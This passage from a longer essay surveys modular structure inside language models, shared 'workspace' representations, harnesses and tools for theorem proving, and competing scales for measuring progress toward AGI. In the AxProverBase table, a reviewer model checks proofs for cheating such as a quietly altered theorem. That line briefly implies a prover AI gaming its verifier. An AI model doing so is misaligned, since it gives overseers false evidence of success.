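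The control for this analysis was GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but showed no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 was given the same tasks as the larger models, so the wording of the tasks probably doesn't explain the division in those models.

The brain saves energy by activating few neurons at a time, which is one proposed reason for its specialisation. Language models also specialise, although nothing in their training penalises active neurons, so specialisation evidently doesn't require pressure to save energy. The researchers suggest that interference is the cause. If the same neurons handled both grammar and physics, an adjustment that improved one could make the other worse. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

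#### How close the match with the brain is

The researchers matched tasks to human brain networks using earlier work rather than new brain scans, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks directly against brain activity. Their result shows that the models divide the tasks roughly as neuroscientists would.

The paper compares this convergence to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately. Language models are less independent of the brain than bats are of birds, because they learn from text that people wrote. People tend to discuss feelings and falling objects in different kinds of passage, so the models may have picked up this division from their writing.

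### How separate the parts are

Suppose each task has a list of 1,000 top neurons, out of a million. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same group share about 229 of them. Tasks from different groups share about 58, and two random lists would share about one. So even tasks of the same kind rely mostly on different top neurons, though tasks of different kinds still share far more than they would by chance.

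The groups also become less distinct as the lists of important neurons get longer. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within groups and 10.2% between them. Longer lists overlap more in any case, but ablation also became less selective. In one Qwen model, interfering with the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a group and by nearly 17 points elsewhere. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, and they work alongside many neurons that the groups share.

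The researchers' form of ablation was also harsh, because it fed the neurons misleading information instead of just removing them. When they set the neurons to their average activity in the same Qwen model, scores fell by 8.0 points on formal reasoning, 6.2 on language, and just under 2 each on physical and social reasoning. Scores on tasks in other groups fell by about 0.6 points. The neurons therefore still mattered more for their own group of tasks than for others, but the model kept most of its ability without them.

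Choosing neurons by task might itself make a network appear to have specialised parts. The study avoids the simplest form of this problem because the researchers always measured the damage on a different task from the one they had used to choose the neurons. But tasks in the same group can have more in common than the ability they test. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same layout, with two worked examples before the question. The researchers also scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a neuron that simply favours numbers could be mistaken for one that does formal reasoning.

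They checked whether similar wording could explain the groups. Clusters based on the meaning of the prompts scored at most 0.39 for agreement with the four groups, much lower than clusters based on neurons. After they allowed for wording, tasks in the same group still shared more neurons than other tasks, but this effect was less than half as large with the best measure of meaning as with the cruder measures. Some of the apparent specialisation may therefore come from subject matter and format.

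### Parts that no single neuron reveals

A network might also have separate parts even when its individual neurons serve several abilities. Suppose one neuron's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A is a signal needed for one task and B a signal needed for another. Both neurons respond to both signals, so switching off either one harms both tasks. But adding the two activities gives 2A, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2B, so each signal can be separated from the other by combining the neurons' activities.

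In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (October 2026) describe a method for finding such combinations. They look for separate parts in three ways. The strictest allows only groups of whole neurons. The next allows a rotation, which mixes neurons but keeps all distances between activity patterns the same, as in the example. The loosest also allows stretching and slanting, within limits.

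To measure a "double dissociation index", they remove the network's part for task A and record the drop in accuracy on both tasks, then do the same with the part for task B.

index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

If removing A's part lowers accuracy by 50 points on A and 5 on B, and removing B's part lowers it by 40 on B and 8 on A, the index is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. A negative result counts as zero.

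Saha and colleagues applied this to networks like those Yang and colleagues had trained in 2019. One type of network used units whose output can't fall below zero, and the other used units whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Yang's group had found no clear clusters in the second type. The two tasks were pointing away from a stimulus and identifying which of two stimuli is stronger.

| Parts allowed | Units that can't go below zero | Units between −1 and 1 |
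|---|---|---|
| Groups of whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Combinations found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations with stretching and slanting | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The network in the right-hand column has two fairly separate parts, but we can see them only if we look at combinations of units rather than single units.

A search this flexible might find parts in anything, so the researchers ran controls. When the two tasks shared most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the index never rose above about 0.05. In ten networks trained on a different problem, the combinations found by the search scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random combinations with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for combinations fitted to shuffled answers. These results suggest that the search needs some real structure to find parts.

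The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts for grammar and meaning in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They checked whether the grammar part was better than the meaning part at finding sentences with the same structure, and whether the meaning part was better at finding sentences with the same meaning. On a scale where 1 means that the meaning part found none of the sentences with the right structure, the grammar part's relative advantage in one small model was 0.33 with groups of whole neurons and 0.94 with the most flexible combinations. The paper's abstract says that ablation separates grammar from meaning, but the researchers didn't switch off either part to test what the model lost. The parts therefore pass the test of selectivity, but nobody has shown that one can fail while the other still works.

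If larger models also use combinations of neurons, studies that count single neurons will underestimate how separate the models' abilities are. But a part made of such a combination is a weaker kind of module, because it has no location of its own, and damage to any one place would affect other parts too.

### Sub-networks that developers build in

Some developers divide the network before training. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large blocks of neurons with several separate "experts" and adds a small network, called a router, that picks a few of them for each token. The model combines their outputs in a weighted sum, such as 0.7 × the output of expert 3 plus 0.3 × the output of expert 8. Developers choose the number of experts, but training sets the parameters of the experts and the router.

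Some networks are divided into experts mainly to save computation. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model often don't match abilities that people would recognise, such as knowledge of law or chemistry. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues, who built Mixtral, reported that its router used the experts in much the same proportions for biology abstracts and philosophy papers. They found clearer patterns related to the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code. Later that year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found more specialisation by subject in OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts in each layer. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts, which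 makes an expert useful only for a rare subject less likely to form.

Developers can encourage a more human division of labour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model's experts to specialise along the lines of brain networks. The model reasoned about as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer. If a brain-like division were what models lacked for general intelligence, we might expect a larger gain in ability, though a single study can't rule out such a gain.

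### A shared workspace

Specialised parts are of limited use unless they can work together. Tooby thought they would need common formats to share information. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training had produced something like a common format in Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first looked for internal patterns that incline a model to say a particular word. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the words the model might produce, now or later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out patterns that incline the model to mention spiders, for example, in general rather than in only one sentence. They call the activity formed by combining a few of these patterns at a time the "J-space", after the Jacobian, the mathematical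 name for a table of such effects.

Besides preparing words, these patterns can represent intermediate steps that affect the model's answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The pattern for "spider" was active while the model worked out the answer, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the pattern produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time.

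A shared format should also let different processes use the same information. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that matched the swap ranked first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the method misses the patterns it uses for them.

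Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French. Asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position across many layers. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Anthropic says in its summary that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is an overstatement if Claude can still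 reason in writing.

#### What "workspace" means here

The name comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Attention limits what gets in, so most processing stays unconscious.

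The J-space matches the theory's description of a small, widely shared store. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity and typically holds about 25 word patterns at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that these amount to about six distinct ideas, because many of the words are related. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark but note important differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals round in loops, while Claude passes each token through its layers once and can return to an idea only through later tokens. The brain's workspace also probably has its own neurons, while the J-space shares neurons with the rest of the model's processing.

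Dehaene and Naccache aren't entirely outside reviewers. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited their article, and discussions with them led to some of the experiments.

A workspace in this sense doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does, and their experiments concern only what the model can report and use. The workspace also needn't be surrounded by sealed-off modules, and they say they have no evidence that the rest of the model's processing is organised that way. The study of 46 tasks found specialised neurons and theirs found a shared format, but nobody has yet traced how information passes from, say, the physical-reasoning neurons through the J-space to the social ones.

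Even so, the finding weakens Fodor's pessimism about understanding the mind's general system. Anthropic's researchers found a modest version of such a system in a network that nobody had designed to have one. They could change its contents and predict many of the effects.

### Separate parts and separate algorithms

Separate groups of neurons can run the same algorithm. Someone can lose a French dictionary and keep a German one, but people look up words in both the same way. The neurons for physical and social reasoning could likewise apply one method to different knowledge. Ablation can't show whether they do. Researchers would have to work out the procedure each group uses, as Nanda and colleagues did for one kind of addition in a tiny network.

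If the procedures differ, one training process has produced several algorithms, and the third premise gives no reason to think that people must invent each one. If they are the same, one algorithm covers more of human ability than the premise suggests. Either result would weaken the argument that AGI is far off because it needs many algorithms.

Finding specialised parts in trained models would not show that training can supply every part a person has. The researchers kept a task for a model only if the model got both versions right at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They needed this rule because it makes little sense to look for the neurons behind an ability that a model lacks, but it means the study could find parts only for abilities the models already had. GPT-2 had no clear division between kinds of reasoning, and much larger models did, so parts seem to form along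 with the abilities they serve. That doesn't tell us whether more training of the same kind would produce a part that models still lack.

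## Systems built from a model and other algorithms

Training doesn't have to supply every part of a general intelligence, because engineers can connect a model to other programs. Developers call the software around a model a harness. *AIProver* (2026) defines it as the software that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use, what it keeps between turns and when it stops. A model that acts repeatedly through a harness is an agent.

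Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that today's best models work partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their output. If so, prediction alone explains only part of how current systems get their results.

### A loop for proving theorems

The division of labour is easiest to see in theorem proving, because the program Lean does one step, checking formal proofs, exactly. Requena, Letson and colleagues built the agent AxProverBase with as few parts as they could (*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, 2026).

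| Step | What handles it |
|---|---|
| Find useful theorems that others have already proved | A search engine for Lean's library |
| Write a proof | A language model |
| Check every line | Lean, which returns error messages or a list of gaps |
| Look for cheating, such as a quietly altered theorem | A language model acting as reviewer |
| Record what went wrong | A language model, which writes short notes for the next round |
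| Try again | An ordinary loop, which stops after a success or 50 rounds |

For example, if a proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name. The model then searches the library for the right name and writes a new proof.

The researchers added the parts one at a time, using 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Without any feedback, each of the models they compared solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 separate attempts. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 see Lean's errors and revise its proof made the largest difference, followed by memory and then library search. Notes that the model wrote for itself led to about 7% more proofs than a full record of its last five attempts, at a 20% lower cost. With all the parts in place and the model allowed to reason for longer, the agent solved 54.7% of the full collection of Putnam problems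 in a single run.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines more algorithms. The Decoder describes how it tackled number 125 on the list of problems Erdős posed. The language model received a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be, along with earlier attempts, each with a rating like a chess player's. It split the proof into smaller goals and sent some of them to AlphaProof, an older system trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems. When a step failed, the model divided it further. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps promising attempts and varies them, coordinated the work. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the full system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

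*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines a model trained to find proofs with tree search and a stage of informal reasoning. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The next rule of a hidden circuit

A model can also hand over calculation by writing code for a computer to run. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured how much this helps. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.

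The task uses a hidden circuit, which we can picture as a row of switches and twelve lights. Each switch has a rule that names three lights, and the rule is active when the switch and all three lights are on. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of rules are active, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the rules found so far and 32 examples that show the switches, the lights and the output. The number of rules found so far is called the depth. The model has to name the three lights in the next rule, whose switch is on in every example, while all later switches are off.

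Suppose the first rule names lights A, B and C, and the second names A, D and E. In one example, both switches are on, only lights A to D are on, and the output is 0. The first rule is active and the second isn't, so the known rules alone would give 1. The next rule must therefore be active too, so its three lights are among A, B, C and D. After enough examples like this, only three lights have been on every time, and those are the three that the rule names.

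Stored answers can't help because the researchers choose each rule at random from 220 possible trios. There are more than 10³⁵ possible lists of fifteen rules, and the earlier rules give no clue to the next one. The examples alone aren't enough either, because the known rules flip the outputs in a way that looks random to anyone who ignores those rules. Koplow and colleagues confirmed this with ideal solvers that lacked some of the information. None of these solvers could do the task from depth 31 onwards.

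The same method works for larger circuits but requires more checks. About half of the earlier switches are on in each example, so a solver has to check roughly 240 rules at depth 15 and 4,080 at depth 255. A model that got 99.9% of these checks right would make no mistakes about 79% of the time at depth 15, but only 2% of the time at depth 255.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
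|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both models did little better at depth 255 than a random guess, which would succeed once in 220 tries. With code, they almost always succeeded. Four of Sol's 50 runs with code at that depth ended in server errors, and counting those as failures would lower its score to 88%.

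Writing a program might have helped by making the models set out the problem clearly. To test this, the researchers let two small Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, solve a step at depth 31 by running code. They kept the whole conversation, including the successful program and its output, then told the models that they could no longer run code and asked for the next rule. Each model got a first try and three revisions. The smaller model was right 0.2% of the time on the first try and 0% of the time after the revisions, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%, which is about what guessing would achieve. For these two models, then, the program helped only when a computer ran it. Nobody repeated this control with Sol or Opus.

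Koplow and colleagues see the results as evidence about reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but the results also fit a narrower reading. Sol evidently knew what to do at depth 15 but was not reliable enough to do it thousands of times at greater depths. Similarly, the 2025 models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but not list the moves. Most people would also fail, even with pencil and paper.

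The task also suits tools unusually well because a short program solves it exactly, which is true of few problems in law or biology. The researchers always supplied the correct earlier rules, so no model had to complete a circuit in which one early mistake would spoil the later steps. They tested the strongest models at only three depths, so the results don't show where between 15 and 127 those models started to fail.

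### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can also affect the model's performance when that software does no calculation. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in two ways. The standard harness gives the model only the notes it wrote on earlier moves. The Provider Adapter also returns the model's hidden reasoning from those moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

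| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary gives 62.7% for one harness and 99.9% for the other, but these are the best runs on each, at different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. TNW points out that Astra did better using the adapter with reasoning switched off than using the standard harness at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

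Neither harness contains a strategy for the games, and Astra's parameters were the same in both. The extra points must come from letting the model keep using what it had already worked out. Returning a model's own reasoning helps only if the reasoning was good, so the model deserves some of the credit that TNW gave the harness in its headline. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

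ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. But people remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter gives a better idea of what a complete system can do. A bare model may score low because it lacks a fairly simple piece of software.

### How much to design by hand

Researchers disagree about how much structure engineers should add. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued for a lot in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has six modules. When a robot reaches for a cup, the perception module estimates where things are. The actor proposes several movements, the world model predicts the result of each, and the cost module scores them, counting a spill as bad. A short-term memory keeps track of the situation, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

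LeCun wants the world model to learn by prediction too, but without predicting every detail. It might predict that the leaves on a tree will move, but not where each leaf will go. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that they had trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, mainly on video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it hadn't encountered in training. V-JEPA 2 covers only part of LeCun's design, and it doesn't show that the full design would lead to AGI.

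LeCun's modules have different functions, such as perceiving or judging, and each is meant to serve every subject. The economist Robin Hanson imagines far more parts. Writing on Overcoming Bias, he compares the brain to a single-celled organism, which makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. The surplus is wasteful, but it gives evolution many ways to perform each chemical task and so makes new ones easier to find. He cites a toy problem in which blind search easily finds new circuits with sixteen logic gates but not with four, even though four would be enough.

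Hanson expects that if intelligence works like this, with no grand theory uniting its parts, AI will improve as people collect more and better tools. Progress would be fairly steady, with occasional jumps when someone finds an unusually important tool or when the collection becomes large enough for an important job. This could take a long time if people have to find the tools one by one, but much less if training produces many at once. Language models do form some specialised parts without anyone designing them.

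Researchers have tried adding tools by hand, including a planner. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models choose steps that look good immediately and neglect what follows. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model, answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a database. It often took an attractive first step that led nowhere, and then rarely recovered. It did better when it had to simulate a few steps ahead before each move. In wider tests, Llama with a full planner often beat the much stronger GPT-4o without one.

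Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing options by their immediate appeal can give arbitrarily bad results, however many options the system considers at once. The proof covers only systems that never look ahead. A reasoning model can write out several possible futures before it acts, so it's unclear whether the proof applies to it.

#### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, warned against hand-built structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding into programs, which helped at first. General methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, later overtook those programs. The lesson is bitter because much of the researchers' work made little difference in the end.

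Sutton considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex, and concluded that people should build methods that discover this complexity instead of trying to write it in. He could therefore accept that intelligence needs many tools and still reject the idea that engineers have to supply them.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compared elaborate hand-designed systems for theorem proving with a simple loop. The loop, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, shows it the errors after every edit and keeps it working until the proof passes or the money runs out. It doesn't tell the model how to plan or divide a proof.

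Goedel-Architect, a rival system, maps out smaller results and assigns separate agents to prove them. Its best score over four runs on the 672 Putnam problems was 597, at about $1.47 per problem. With the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 in one run at $1.08 per problem. Another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, needed a special team of sub-agents with a $1,000 budget for the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved it alone for $81.52. This comparison is less even because Numina-Lean-Agent relied mainly on a different model.

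Moalla and colleagues also tried h1 on 236 targets listed as open, and it settled eight. They could compare h1 with hand-designed systems on 707 benchmark problems, and found only two that a hand-designed system solved but h1 did not when using the same model or its direct successor. One was Erdős problem 125, which the full AlphaProof Nexus solved while all sixteen attempts with h1 failed. h1 later solved the other using GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers can't rule out that some models had seen solutions to the older problems in training, which would make the hand-designed systems look less necessary.

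The harness still affects the score. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. In AxProverBase, 42% of the failed checks occurred because the model requested a part of Lean's library that didn't exist. The file in h1 loads the whole library in advance, so the model can't make that mistake. Removing h1's tools for looking things up and testing fragments lowered its score from 69 to 49.

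How often h1 summarised its work also mattered. It solved 50 of the 100 problems when it cleared the conversation and kept only a summary after every turn, 72 when it did this every ten turns, and 60 when it waited 200 turns. People designed all of these features. The bitter lesson seems to hold here for advice on how to prove a theorem, but much less for the workspace in which the model proves it.

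### Tools that models write for themselves

The choice between hand-built and learned parts is less stark when a model can write programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, sometimes amounting to a small software library. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one to handle combat and another to deal with moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

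No engineer had to anticipate that a game would need a patrol simulator. If models can produce specialised algorithms when a problem needs them, we can't infer much about how many algorithms people must write from how many AGI needs. Some developers also let the harness change. In *AIProver*, each round of development first adapts the harness to the current model and then trains the model inside it.

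A sceptic can fairly answer that finding a route through a maze is a textbook exercise. Astra combined known methods and fitted them to a new game. This is useful programming, but it falls short of the inventions that Roitblat believes general intelligence requires. The games also follow fixed rules, so a program that predicts them correctly once will keep doing so. A program to predict how a customer will react to a price rise would be much harder to write and test.

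### What this does to the argument

Even if the third premise is right and AGI needs a combination of different algorithms, engineers are already building such combinations. AlphaProof Nexus contains a language model, an evolutionary algorithm, a prover trained by reinforcement learning and a proof checker. Evidence that a model does better with other algorithms therefore supports the third premise but weakens the conclusion that AGI is far off. Databases, compilers and tree search have existed for decades, contrary to the sceptical argument's assumption that everything besides memorisation and prediction is unbuilt.

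The sceptic's better reply is that the model still does the hard part. A computer ran thousands of checks on the hidden circuit, but the model had to choose which checks to run. Lean can reject a bad proof but doesn't suggest a good one. Requena and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from the same loop. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 of 100 very advanced algebra problems at $113 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38.

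If the model does the hard part, these systems consist of one large learned component and several small programs that engineers understand well. They don't much resemble the dozens of sophisticated systems in the second premise. The number of separate algorithms would then no longer be the obstacle, so the sceptic would have to name something that neither the model nor any available program can do.

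These systems may struggle to judge work that has no exact checker. No program can confirm that a legal strategy is sound or that a company should enter a new market. A second language model can review the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors. Even in mathematics, the proof checker Lean checks only whether a proof proves the formal statement it is given. Moalla and colleagues' system validly disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about shapes that mathematicians proved two decades ago, because the person who wrote that version had left out a condition. The researchers could spot the mistake because they already knew the conjecture was true. Where nobody knows the answer and no checker like Lean exists, running the system for longer produces more drafts but no reliable way to choose between them.

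## Which abilities are still missing

To check whether today's AI covers only a small part of general intelligence, we have to list the parts and measure each one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and grouping the ones on which the same people tended to do well.

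| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about a geometric sequence | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
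| Long-term memory storage | Repeat an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The list may be incomplete, because the theory groups tests by how people's scores vary. An ability that everyone had to the same degree wouldn't appear on it, even if machines lacked that ability.

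The scores are also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a rival list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). It also has ten items, but they include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of those adults each system beats on each ability. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they note that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

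One of their benchmarks requires a system to beat the median person on all ten abilities, which is harder than it sounds. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. The real share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but most people would still fall short on at least one ability.

The two groups also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that tools can hide a missing ability, a problem they call "capability contortion". This matters most for memory. If the software around a model saves notes, the system could repeat an address it was given this morning even though the model itself has stored nothing.

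### How the scoring rule decides the answer

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its average is 81%, which sounds close to AGI, but if a system is only as good as its weakest ability, it scores 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, covers both rules with one formula:

overall score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together) as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

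| Rule | Nine abilities at 90%, memory at 0% | Nine abilities at 90%, memory at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% | 84% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 81% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% |

A modest improvement in memory hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean from 0% to 81%. So two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether this system had made a little progress towards AGI or come most of the way.

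Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on how he handles scores of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had replaced them with 1%, it would have been about 39%.

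He also pointed out that 24% was close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. The best scores on that test have since passed 95%, so the two scores will still be close for newer models only if their weakest abilities have improved as much.

The total also depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed gains nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new. If memory storage carried half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 32%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics carried 30% each and the other seven abilities shared the last 10%, it would rise to 91%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can mislead, so they recommend publishing all ten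 scores.

### Why intelligence may have no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no set of weights for scoring general intelligence is the right one. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type matters. For any formula that gives a system one score, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

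Human abilities are also a peculiar selection, so using them as the standard doesn't solve this. People learn to speak easily but find abstract logic hard, and they can't sense electric fields in water as some fish do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and prone to mistakes that few people would make. Neither an obvious blunder nor a brilliant result in one area can therefore prove whether a system has general intelligence.

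If they are right, the fourth premise, that prediction is 5% of general intelligence, isn't a measurement, and it can't be true or false until someone chooses the weights and defends them. The same objection applies to the optimistic claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 19 models on five tests and reports that one underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores, which is some evidence for a single scale. But the tests cover only knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, not lasting memory or long projects. The models also range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models from late 2024 and after. Skills that developers improved over the same period would rise together even if they had no common source.

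GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks at least as high overall under any sensible weighting. Someone with a particular purpose can also justify particular weights. A law firm, for example, could weight each ability by how much its lawyers use it. But neither kind of comparison measures the distance to general intelligence, so it is more useful to look at what each missing ability would take to build.

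### Continual learning and lasting memory

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use, after training has ended. A new accountant who is told once how the firm lays out its balance sheet will still do it that way next month. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because their parameters stay fixed during use.

The ability to learn from earlier tasks is hard to test because a strong model may do well on later ones without it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) deals with this by hiding a pattern in each of six kinds of work, including database queries and demand forecasts. For example, a shop's sales might drop whenever a nearby school closes. A model's training can't have covered this pattern, so the model improves only if it learns from earlier cases.

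*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger test, with 120 tasks that more than 50 experts wrote based on 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This small gain is better evidence of a gap in learning than the 47.7%, because a system can also fail a level that is too hard for it.

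The main reply is that software can supply the memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave a model an external store of lessons drawn from the outcomes of its attempts and from later corrections, without changing its parameters. Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often with this store as with a fixed set of documents. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The stored lessons also helped a different model, so one agent's experience could benefit a whole organisation.

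But 62 of those 84 tasks remained unsolved. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that searching documents and rereading long histories can't replace memory over days or weeks, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider this kind of memory the only gap on the list that needs a "standard breakthrough", about as large as the one that produced reasoning models, and expect ordinary engineering to close the others. Khoja helped write the definition, so this isn't an independent assessment of it.

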